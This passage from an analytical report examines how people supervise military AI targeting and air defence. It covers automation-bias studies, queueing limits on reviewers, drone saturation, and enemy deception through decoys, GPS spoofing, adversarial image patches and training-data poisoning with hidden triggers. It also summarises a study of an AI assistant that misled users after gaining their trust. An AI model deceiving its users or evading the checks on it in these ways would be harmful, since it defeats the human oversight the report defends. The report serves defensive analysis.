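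The trainees' own judgement was not always good, either. The Australian team describes them as hesitant to shoot, but its statistical estimates suggest otherwise. With clear footage and a wrong label, a trainee facing somebody in military clothing made the right decision 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person held an unusually shaped camera, which means that they shot most of the people with cameras. Large majorities felt they had chosen correctly after both right and wrong decisions. Operators who trust their own eyes over a computer improve decisions only if they identify targets more accurately than the computer does.

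### Explanations and claims about testing

In the Israeli study, giving people more detail about a recommendation closed the gap between software and human analysts. According to the abstract, explainable AI features, which show some of the reasons for a recommendation, also led to more thoughtful evaluations. A designer might take this as a reason to add explanations to every targeting system.

The case for adding explanations is incomplete. An explanation helps if it raises approval of good targets more than approval of bad ones. If it raises both equally, the extra approvals will include extra mistakes. Closing the gap with human analysts does not show which of these happened. Kahn and colleagues, citing a review by Romeo and Conti, point out that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI.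 They report better results from designs that push people to verify the computer's answer independently. For a targeting officer, a link to the original drone footage or to a report from another source is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph on why the software chose the target.

People also follow a system slightly more when told it has been extensively tested. In the nine-country survey of 9,000 people, this information raised the switching rate for AI advice by 1.7 percentage points, after allowing for other differences. The effect was mostly among people who already trusted AI more than average. Participants followed a human analyst more than an AI when both had been tested, but followed the AI more when it was still in testing and the human was still in training.

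West Point cadets reacted more strongly, switching 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. They cared little whether it was a person or an algorithm. The matched public sample barely distinguished between the two descriptions of testing. Kahn and colleagues read the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust, and in a well-run army it might be, since test results should affect how much a crew relies on a system. In this experiment, though, the researchers randomised whether advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. In the field, such a claim might be true of the conditions in which engineers tested the system but false of those in which the crew is using it.

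### Why the results differ

The results line up fairly well with how easily people could check the machine for themselves.

| Study | What participants could check | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | They watched the person and the object on film | No significant effect of labels |
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | They compared a partly hidden aircraft with a guide | Cadets followed 8% of wrong advice, the public 18% |
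| Horowitz and Kahn, all rounds | As above, but in half the rounds a key feature was fully hidden | Switched in 23% of all cases |
| Holbrook and colleagues | They relied on memory of a brief image | Reversed 58% of answers when the robot disagreed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | They read information supplied with the recommendation | Approved strikes less readily on AI advice than on human advice |

The first four rows use different measures and different people, so the pattern could partly be a coincidence. But the individual studies contain similar evidence. In the nine-country survey, people switched answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. Holbrook's participants were more likely to keep an answer if they were initially confident in it. The Australian trainees said that labels affected them more when the footage was blurred. These results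 fit the condition of independent evidence. People tend to judge by what they see, and to accept the machine's answer if they cannot see the target for themselves.

The Israeli study does not fit into this order because it compared two sources of advice and did not measure how often people followed wrong advice. It was also an experimental survey with simulated scenarios, according to the project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. A soldier answering a survey about killing civilians knows that caution is the respectable answer, and might be less cautious with a commander waiting for targets. Press reports that officers in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds would be consistent with this, if they are accurate. Kahn and colleagues note that organisations can also cause over-reliance, because soldiers with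 no personal bias can still rely too much on a system if standard procedure is to accept its output.

High stakes can probably make operators trust the machine either more or less. In a planned strike, the obvious danger is killing civilians, and an officer who hesitates can usually wait for more information. Consistent with this, Israeli participants became more averse to AI as the expected collateral damage rose. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming straight at it faces the opposite risk, since doubting a true warning could get the crew killed. An article for Brookings on American troops and AI cites a 2017 finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft over drones when ground forces were under fire, although drone operators disputed it. People under threat may trust whatever they believe will protect them, human or machine, and for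 an air defence crew that is often the machine.

A more important difference from real weapons is that the machines in these experiments were very unreliable. In the four studies that controlled the accuracy of the machine's advice, it was wrong about half the time. A fielded system would be right much more often, which should make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a computer be right 500 times has less reason to check the next answer than one who has just seen it make a mistake. None of the military experiments came close to testing this. The Australian team recommends using a machine that is 80% reliable in future work, which would be an improvement but is still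 low for a system that a crew relies on every day.

People in the American and nine-country experiments also found it easier to resist the machine because they committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Someone who has already said "friendly" at least has a reason to ask why the computer disagrees. A Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first, as the symbol on the screen, and if that symbol is hostile, may never form an independent opinion.

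All the experiments also waited for the participant to decide, so none tested a weapon with a person on the loop. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one half of automation bias, acting on wrong advice, and could not measure the other, failing to act when a machine gives no warning. Such failures matter more with an on-the-loop weapon, because an operator who doesn't notice a problem and so does nothing has in effect allowed the attack.

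The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and an Australian session about 20, which is too short to tire participants or test their vigilance. Air defence crews may wait for days before anything happens. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions about ethics, notes that most earlier work tested only short interactions. Time pressure was also mild or hard to isolate. Some Australian participants found their 20-second clips too long. The nine-country survey shortened the time limit and hid more of the aircraft in the same rounds, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

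### What carries over to real crews

Neither the exact rates nor the claim that military training protects people from automation bias carries over to working crews. The cadets' result is encouraging, but they were students in one introductory course who received a small course bonus for completing the survey, whether or not they answered correctly. Their result is weak evidence of how a tired crew would behave after months of working with an accurate system.

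Soldiers probably have no general habit of obeying computers or of ignoring them. The same person can do either, depending on what they can see, what they have heard about the system and whether they have recently caught it in an error. A claim that "operators over-trust AI" or "soldiers distrust AI" is incomplete unless it specifies the task. People probably also follow wrong advice less often when they can check it against something they trust. This likely holds for real crews too, since the effect appeared among both students and the general public and fits the Tornado shootdown.

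Aversion to the machine can also get people killed, for example if a crew that has seen several false alarms in a week waits too long to respond to a real missile. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion, but it is a doubtful one because the crew misread the computer and did not knowingly overrule it.

An enemy can exploit operators who trust the machine too much or too little. A crew that accepts a false track may shoot down a friendly aircraft, and a crew that doubts a true one may let an enemy missile through.

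No fixed level of trust is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a computer classifies 95% of tracks correctly, while an operator working alone gets 77% right, as the cadets did in practice. Over 1,000 tracks, an operator who always follows the computer makes 50 mistakes, and one who always ignores it makes 230. Now suppose an enemy makes the computer misclassify 100 tracks without fooling the operator. On those tracks, the operator who follows the computer is wrong all 100 times, and the one who ignores it is wrong about 23 times. To do well in both situations, the operator has to recognise which one they are in, and they can't do that from the computer's past record.

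## Can an enemy present more targets than a person can judge?

An operator needs time to check whether the computer is right about a track. An enemy can take that time away without tampering with the computer, by sending more drones, missiles and decoys than the crew can examine before they arrive. Most writing on saturation is about defenders running out of interceptors, but an attack can also leave supervisors too little time to judge each target while the launchers are still full.

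### One reviewer and a queue

If one person reviews every track before a weapon may fire, and a review takes 20 seconds on average, that person can finish three a minute. But tracks arrive at uneven intervals and some reviews take much longer than 20 seconds, so a queue forms even when arrivals average well below three a minute. If each track needs a decision within 60 seconds of appearing, some can miss that deadline while they wait.

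Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, gives the share of tracks that get a decision in time:

P(in time) = 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)d)

Here μ is the number of reviews the person can finish per minute, λ is the number of tracks that arrive per minute, and d is the deadline in minutes. With two arrivals a minute, the exponent is −(3 − 2) × 1 = −1, and the share is 1 − 0.37, or 63%.

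| Arrivals per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision | Decisions within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 seconds | 86% |
| 2 | 67% | 60 seconds | 63% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 200 seconds | 26% |
| 3 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

The share of targets judged in time depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, which is the rate at which they can judge targets (μ) minus the rate at which targets arrive (λ). Raising arrivals from one a minute to two lowers that share by 23 percentage points, and adding only 0.7 more a minute lowers it by another 37. At three or more a minute, the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts.

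The extra objects can overload the reviewer without fooling anybody. If one armed drone arrives each minute along with 1.7 unarmed ones, the reviewer may identify every unarmed drone correctly and still reach only 26% of the armed ones in time. Speed also helps the attacker by leaving less time to decide. With one arrival a minute and 30 seconds to decide, the reviewer reaches 63% in time, the same share as with two arrivals a minute and a full minute to decide.

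In the model, tracks arrive at random at a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The reviewer takes tracks in order of arrival, never tires and never abandons one. The last assumption is too pessimistic, because a sensible crew would drop a track once its deadline had passed. Its performance would then not collapse completely, but at six arrivals a minute it could still judge at most half of the tracks.

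Other assumptions overstate what the reviewer can handle. An enemy can bunch its attack, and if 30 tracks appear at once, the reviewer will finish only about three in the first minute. The reviews will probably be worse too. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. This reviewer reaches 70% when 2.1 tracks arrive per minute.

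### How many vehicles can one operator watch?

Supervisors may also have to divide their attention among several drones of their own. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles that one operator can control effectively. In the basic formula, neglect time is how long a vehicle can look after itself before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right:

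fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for four minutes unattended and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5. But five such drones keep the operator constantly busy, and the arrangement works only if no two need help at once.

In practice, a drone may have to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one has to wait. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The corrected formula adds waiting time to interaction time before dividing. If each drone in the example waits an average of one minute, the fan-out is 4 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3.

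To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer trainees, supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Under the heavier workload, counting waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Most of the delay came from problems the operator had overlooked, which caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, and the estimate still fell by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the general direction is plausible. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, also concludes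 that older fan-out models are too optimistic.

How many things a person can supervise at once depends on the task. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), describes an experiment in which people could manage 16 missiles in flight before their performance declined. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports that 16 people running a simulated search-and-rescue mission scored best with four to six robots. With eight, they tended to send too many into the building and failed to get them all out in time. They could have left some robots idle, but only three people did, which suggests that operators often don't recognise when they have taken on too much.

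An enemy can lower the limit by making drones need help more often. If threats and forced route changes make each drone in the example need help after one minute instead of four, the basic fan-out falls from five to two. An army that had assigned five drones to each operator after a trial without enemy interference would then have fewer than half the operators it needed.

### What a crew can do when it falls behind

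A crew that cannot keep up with the number of targets may hold fire on those it has not judged, and so let part of the attack through. It may also shorten its reviews or let the computer fire without approval.

Shorter reviews can look like a success to a commander who tracks only punctuality. In the queue model, with 2.7 arrivals a minute, cutting the average review from 20 seconds to 10 raises the share finished on time from 26% to 96%. But if the reviewer had been using those 10 seconds to check a second source, the crew loses that independent evidence. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster and less accurately because they did not use all the available cues.

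With automatic fire, the person may still have a veto but little chance to use it. Say 30 tracks appear at once and the computer labels all of them as missiles, although one is a friendly aircraft. If the operator has a minute before the weapon fires, they can look at about three tracks, so the aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of getting a review. In a quieter hour, with one track a minute, the chance would have been 86%. The weapon, the crew and the rules are the same in both cases. An enemy can therefore choose when supervision becomes nominal. (A commander can overload reviewers in much the same way by demanding more targets.)

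Refusing to use automatic fire is not a good answer either. Hawley, who has warned for years about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that a high level of automation is "clearly" necessary against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. Hawley also says a crew can be "too closely on-the-loop", meaning that it trusts the automation too little to give it enough freedom to work.

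In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) take a similar position. They prefer having operators approve actions to having them veto actions, because approving keeps people engaged, but they make an exception when there is almost no time. The exception is hard to avoid, but an attacker can create the conditions in which it applies.

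### Mixed salvos in Ukraine

Russia's drone campaign is the largest public example of saturation. Its main weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that flies into its target and explodes. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 drones of this general type in December 2025, of which 3,065 were armed strike drones and the rest decoys. Decoys usually made up a larger share of mass attacks. A decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*.

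Russia has continued to mix decoys with attack drones. On the night before 1 November 2026, it sent 433 drones, including 64 jet-powered Shaheds and an unspecified number of decoys, and Ukraine had shot down 371 by the morning report, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). If the 433 drones had arrived evenly over about 15 hours, the whole country would have faced roughly one every two minutes, and the single reviewer in the queue model would have judged 92% of them in time. Saturation therefore depends less on the nightly total than on how many drones reach one crew at once.

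The share of Russian drones that hit something rose from 2.6% in February 2025 to 18.7% in October, while monthly launches grew from 3,904 to 5,298. *Russia's Massed Strikes*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes a similar rise to new tactics. Russia staggered its launches and overlapped the flight paths, which forced the defenders to spread out. It also flew some drones higher to exploit gaps in radar coverage.

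The largest attacks generally had the lowest hit rates, which suggests that numbers alone did not overwhelm the defence. Anokhin reports that 39 of 635 drones (6%) hit a target on the night of 22 December 2025, whereas 40% to 50% did in some attacks by 100 to 200 drones. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that monitors the air war, gives interception rates of 93% to 96% for three major strikes in June and July 2026, above the June average of about 90%.

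This does not show that saturation fails. Large attacks often go deep into Ukraine, which gives defenders more time, while many of the most successful strikes are close to the front or the border. Anokhin also argues that drones in a mass attack serve mainly to exhaust air defences so that missiles get through, in which case the drones' hit rate leaves out much of their effect.

In 2026, the speed of Russia's drones seems to have caused Ukraine more trouble than their number. In July, Russia used fewer drones than before, yet the interception rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8%, mainly because more of them were fast, newer models, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. In October, Ukraine stopped 89% of conventional Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Ukraine then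 improved quickly, shooting down 77% of jet-powered drones in one week of late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*) and 80% by early December, according to its commander-in-chief (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

These results fit the queue model, in which halving the time to decide can harm the defence as much as doubling the number of arrivals. But fast drones are also harder to catch, and none of these figures measures how often a crew had an interceptor ready but ran out of time to decide. Ukraine's rates also come from its own counts, although independent monitors rely on much the same data.

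### Mixed salvos in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran attacked the Gulf states with drones and missiles together. The United Arab Emirates alone faced 1,422 drones and 246 missiles between 1 and 8 March, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. The paper describes large waves meant to disrupt infrastructure and make the defenders use costly interceptors. By about 10 March, the UAE had intercepted 1,385 of 1,475 drones (94%), and two of 262 ballistic missiles had struck the country, according to official figures in the Emirati newspaper Aletihad.

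To achieve this success, Gulf forces fired more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the first ten days, out of an estimated regional stock of 1,800 to 2,300, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article cites Ukrainian military advisers in the region who said that crews had fired "thoughtlessly", using several of their best missiles against drones without classifying the threats first. This is probably the closest thing to public evidence that crews under mass attack skip checks, but it is second-hand, and the advisers were complaining about waste, not about attacks on friendly aircraft.

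The loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait is weak evidence about overloaded missile crews, because the suspected shooter is a fighter jet. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on an analysis by the think tank JINSA, blames the loss on heavy fire, which may well have contributed.

### Ways to relieve the reviewer

Software could sort the tracks before a person sees them. If it can safely set aside 60% of them, the person has about 1.1 arrivals a minute to review instead of 2.7, and the share reviewed on time rises from 26% to 85%. Doing this safely is difficult because some decoys may be armed. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026), the Gerbera, one of Russia's standard decoys, now has a version with a 25-kilogram warhead, so identifying a drone as a Gerbera no longer shows that it is harmless. On the December night when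 Russia sent 635 drones, about 400 were armed. If a filter had wrongly set aside 5% of those, a hypothetical rate, about 20 armed drones would have gone unreviewed.

Ranking tracks is safer than discarding them, because the reviewer can still reach the bottom of the list if there is time. But ranking can also go wrong. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the software highlighted upcoming periods of heavy work and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the mission, and their drones queued for as long as those of operators who had only a plain table. Crandall and colleagues conclude that computed priorities should guide operators and not dictate to them. Neither ranking nor discarding catches a confident mistake, because software that classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile with high confidence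 will not send it to a person as a doubtful case.

Adding reviewers works well at first. A second reviewer working from the same queue raises the share of tracks reviewed on time from 26% to 91%, but if the enemy then adds three tracks a minute, the share falls back to 24%. At the prices above, three more decoys cost less than $10,000, and a trained reviewer takes far longer to add or replace than a decoy. Reviewers would also be idle most nights, which reduces vigilance. Crews in quiet areas could help those under attack, but only if the network between them still works.

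Cheaper interceptors, such as the drones that Ukraine now uses against Shaheds, change what the reviewer has to decide. A crew with plenty of ammunition loses little by shooting at a decoy, so it no longer has to tell armed drones from unarmed ones. It still has to make sure that the target isn't a friendly aircraft, and the low price of a shot may tempt it to skip that check too. If each interceptor needs its own pilot, a shortage of pilots may replace the shortage of missiles. War on the Rocks suggests that good defence may have to start with something as basic as a fence, which nobody needs to approve before it can work.

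### Automatic fire for some targets only

A commander could also allow automatic fire against incoming missiles and require human approval for everything else. The case is strong for ballistic missiles, because they leave little time for approval and fly very differently from aircraft.

The case for automatic firing is weaker against slow drones. Defenders may have hours of warning when a Shahed is on a long flight, and their own aircraft share the sky with it. The Armed Forces of Ukraine list fighters and army aviation among the forces that hunt these drones, so a battery that fired automatically at anything resembling a Shahed could endanger the crews chasing it. Jet-powered drones fall between slow drones and missiles, and the pressure to treat them like missiles will grow as they get faster.

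Even for missiles, the limit works only if the computer classifies tracks correctly. It would not have prevented either of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, because both began with a track labelled as a missile. Restricting automatic fire to certain areas and altitudes, and keeping friendly aircraft out of them, would give more protection, but this is hardest to arrange during an attack.

Someone must also decide when automatic fire starts and stops. An enemy can prompt a crew to switch it on by launching a few missiles, and a crew that expects more has little reason to switch it off. Patriot units kept using automatic mode in 2003 even though missiles were rare. The system could instead require human approval again after a set time unless a commander renewed permission for automatic fire. That would protect friendly aircraft between salvos, but the permission might lapse just as the next salvo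 arrived.

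## Can an enemy deceive the supervisor through the machine?

Extra time helps a crew only if it has something reliable to check the machine against. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but nothing it could consult contradicted the false symbol on its screen. An enemy can create the same situation on purpose by falsifying what the machine senses or what it has learned. The supervisor would then be looking for the machine's mistake using evidence from the same machine.

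### What a second check is worth

Suppose a computer misclassifies 2% of tracks, and an operator misses 10% of its errors. Out of 1,000 tracks, the computer gets 20 wrong and the operator corrects 18, which leaves 2 wrong, or 0.2%. The operator can do this only with evidence independent of the computer. If both rely on the same false picture and the operator misses 90% of the errors, 18 tracks stay wrong, or 1.8%. If the enemy also raises the computer's error rate to 20%, 180 tracks stay wrong, or 18%.

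| Tracks still wrong after the operator's check | Operator has independent evidence, misses 10% of errors | Operator shares the false picture, misses 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Computer wrong on 2% of tracks | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Computer wrong on 20% of tracks | 2% | 18% |

Independent evidence would let the operator limit the damage to 2% even while the computer was wrong a fifth of the time. Restoring the computer's normal accuracy would limit it to about the same level (1.8%), but independent evidence can also expose tricks that engineers didn't foresee and so couldn't protect the computer against.

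These figures are invented, and the 10% would be the hardest to estimate in practice. A peacetime trial measures how well operators catch accidental errors, many of which look odd. An enemy will prefer to cause errors that also look right to a person, so operators who caught 90% of mistakes in trials may catch far fewer in war.

Adding sensors does not automatically solve the problem. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe an Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Nobody was trying to fool the car, but two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) failed to identify her. The car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and discarded the record of her movements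 each time. A majority vote among the sensors would have failed, because a case that is unusual for one sensor can be unusual for another. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software keep a history of each object and match new detections to it, even if the object's label changes.

### Decoys

In a night exercise at China's Zhurihe training grounds, a "Blue" force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified as the artillery of a "Red" force. Many of the targets were decoy guns and devices that imitated the signatures of real units. Firing gave away Blue's positions, and it had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the organisers stopped the exercise. Peter Singer of the think tank New America and Tye Graham describe the exercise in *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, 2025).

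With a decoy, the supervisor sees a genuine image of a false gun. Checking the original footage is a good defence against software errors, but it may not help here, because the footage also shows what looks like a gun. A supervisor can usually detect a decoy by something its maker did not copy, such as the vehicle tracks, supply lorries and daily routine of a real battery. A second kind of sensor may also expose it, though Chinese companies now sell camouflage that works against radar, infrared and cameras together, as well as inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. A targeting officer who can watch a site for a day has a fair chance of noticing that nobody brings it ammunition, but an air defence crew does not have time to do this.

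The exercise is only modest evidence about supervision. The Red commander described it as a success, and the article does not report whether Blue's officers examined the images or simply accepted the software's findings. Decoys also fooled people long before they had software to help them.

### False signals

If an enemy spoofs a drone's satellite navigation receiver, the supervisor may see its symbol follow the planned route on the map while the drone itself is somewhere else. The drone's camera can expose this because it still shows the ground the drone is actually flying over. An inertial system can also expose it, because it works out position from the vehicle's own movements and needs no outside signal. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, engineers and other aviation specialists, warns that a receiver can still hold false data after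 it appears to have recovered.

Pilots may not use a second source of information even when they have one on board. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, had 30 student pilots fly three short flights while a script falsified their navigation data. On one flight, a moving map still showed the aircraft's true position. Across the three flights, the students spent an average of 71% of their viewing time on the group of readings that included the falsified ones. All of them seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. That assumption can help, because a pilot who distrusts one instrument may check another, but it led some of the students to follow the wrong emergency procedure.

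The students took an average of 47 seconds to respond, which would have used up most of the Patriot crew's minute. Advanced students averaged 42 seconds and beginners 52. Durieux and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant, but their test result is exactly what you get if you compare the three groups' average times with the group numbers 1, 2 and 3, so it is not evidence that experience makes pilots faster. The set-up was also artificial. On two of the flights, the script changed the airspeed reading, which a real aircraft gets from air pressure, not satellites. The researchers also deliberately left out alarms and air traffic control, either of which might have alerted the students.

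### Crafted images

An image classifier is a program trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects. Researchers can calculate small changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it, although a person sees nothing unusual. In one case, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on a simple classifier. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

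Those attacks altered the digital picture directly, which an enemy could do only from inside the defender's network. To test a more realistic version, the RAND team printed patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove through high desert. The patterns had cut detection to nearly zero in digital form, but outdoors they worked only from some heights and stopped working once the Jeep became small in the picture. The team concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are less dangerous to the US military than academic papers imply, and that cheaper, traditional methods of hiding often work better.

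The team also calculated that even if a pattern fooled the software in 99% of video frames, the software would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This estimate is too optimistic if the errors are not independent. Consecutive frames show the same pattern from almost the same angle, so the software might miss the vehicle for a full minute and then detect it consistently for the next.

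A more important limit is that RAND studied only attacks that hide real targets, and left for later those that make a harmless object look like a target. A supervisor who opens the picture has a good chance of catching a false target, because they will see, for example, a turtle labeled "rifle". But they won't be shown a hidden target, because in RAND's scenario, as in many real systems, people review only what the software has detected. To find what the software missed, someone has to spot-check images in which it found nothing.

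Once people know about a trick, they can often fix the software quickly. In a simulation of radar images, reflectors on vehicles lowered a detection program's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining restored it to 56%. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, when the advantage went to whichever side noticed sooner that a device had stopped working. They write that how long it takes to notice such a failure in AI depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

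### Corrupted data

An enemy can also tamper with the examples that software learns from, which engineers call data poisoning. The software may then consistently misjudge one type of object, or it may behave normally in every test and go wrong only when a particular feature appears in an image. The supervisor sees a system with an excellent record and nothing unusual on the screen.

An enemy may be able to corrupt the software's training data without having access to it. Jacob Simpson pointed out in the Australian defence publication The Forge in 2020 that no real data exist for future wars, so armies will train much of their software on simulations built from intelligence assessments. An enemy who deceives the analysts in peacetime can cause them to put false information into that data. If the software keeps learning in service, the enemy can also repeat an unusual activity until the software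 treats it as routine. Simpson proposed these methods for Australia to use and did not report that anyone had used them.

An operator on shift has little chance of detecting any of this, so most of the defence has to come earlier. Engineers can record where each batch of data came from, test the software on data that its supplier never handled, and compare it with a second model trained on different data. It also helps to trace intelligence reports to their origin, because three matching entries in a database can look like strong confirmation when they all repeat one false report.

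### Alarms that nobody believes

An enemy can also use the supervisor's experience of the machine to deceive them. A warning system might detect 99% of hostile tracks and raise a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 tracks include 100 hostile ones, which set off 99 alarms, and 99,900 harmless ones, which set off 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true.

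A crew that has learned from experience that most alarms are false is right to doubt any single alarm, and an enemy can increase that doubt. If decoys or interference raised the false alarm rate to 5%, fewer than 2% of alarms would be true. But on the night of an attack, which the enemy knows in advance and the crew does not, one track in ten might be hostile. With the original 1% false alarm rate, about 92% of alarms would then be true, and a crew that still dismissed them would be making a terrible mistake.

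A second sensor of equal quality would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. It would confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 91% of confirmed alarms would be true even in quiet times. If the cause of the false alarms triggered both sensors, the second would confirm all 999, and the share of alarms that were true would stay at about 9%.

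Civil aviation provides the best field evidence of how false alarms affect people. Many airliners have a system that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the pilots of an impending collision with the ground. False satellite signals make it issue warnings where there is no danger, sometimes hours after the aircraft has left the affected area. OPSGROUP called the number of false alerts "astounding" and saw an "increasing normalization of risk". Its *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* reports that false alerts have become routine and that many crews now inhibit the system. The FAA's *GPS Interference*, a briefing by the US aviation regulator, describes pilots as having to choose between ignoring a warning and carrying out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. The regulator's later guidance, which the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* summarises,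 lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots.

Interference affects around 900 flights a day, according to a researcher quoted by ABC 17 News in 2026. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone targeting a particular civilian aircraft, and attributes nearly all the spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts. The pilots' loss of confidence is thus mostly a side effect, and an enemy who set out to undermine a weapons crew's confidence could probably do so at least as effectively. But these sources rely mainly on pilots' reports and do not measure how often pilots have ignored true warnings.

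### Trust as a target

An enemy can provoke false alarms to make a crew distrust a system that works. It can also leave a weakness unexploited so that the crew keeps trusting a system that will fail. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps captain, calls these aims "unjustified mistrust" and "unjustified trust".

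Thompson notes that creating either mistrust or unjustified trust can go wrong for the deceiver. Mistrust is hard to maintain because users see a sound system keep giving right answers. Unjustified trust is more dangerous. An opponent who relies on a compromised targeting system may bomb civilians, which could escalate the war in a way that neither side wanted. Or the opponent may find and repair the fault, and then have a working system that its crew trusts.

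Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe another limit on the attacker. Every visible error gives users a reason to rely on the software less, and once they stop relying on it, further errors no longer affect their decisions. The paper's simulation suggests that the timing of errors can matter more than their number. An attacker who wants to keep influencing decisions has reason to limit visible errors, but one who only wants the crew to switch the system off has no reason to hide them.

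People have shown the same weakness in a laboratory. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave 25 teams of students an AI assistant that behaved normally at first and later misled them. The teams' scores fell before they learned to distrust the assistant. The task was a trivia game that revealed the right answer after every round. A targeting officer may wait weeks to learn whether a strike hit the right building, or may never find out, so the officer would probably take longer to become suspicious.

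Simpson goes further and makes the enemy's loss of trust in its own system the "central goal", suggesting that one successful deception might impair that trust permanently. Trust does recover slowly after a visible failure, but "permanently" seems too strong. Pilots still navigate by satellite after years of spoofing, largely because it works well almost everywhere outside the spoofed areas. An army can speed up recovery by explaining to its crews what went wrong and showing them that the repaired system now passes the test it failed.

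### What military writers propose

Chinese writers have given the most detailed descriptions of attacks on an opponent's AI. Defense One reports that in May 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divided "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argued for attacking all three at once. Attacks on data include false signatures and corrupted examples. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from bombing data centres to flooding sensors with noise.

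Some Chinese writing is explicitly about the people who use the machines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) reports that the PLA's concept of AI-driven cognitive warfare includes manipulating an enemy's perceptions and degrading its ability to make decisions. PLA Daily also warned in April 2025 that the PLA's own commanders could become dependent on technology, and recommended war games in which they practise spotting and overruling bad advice.

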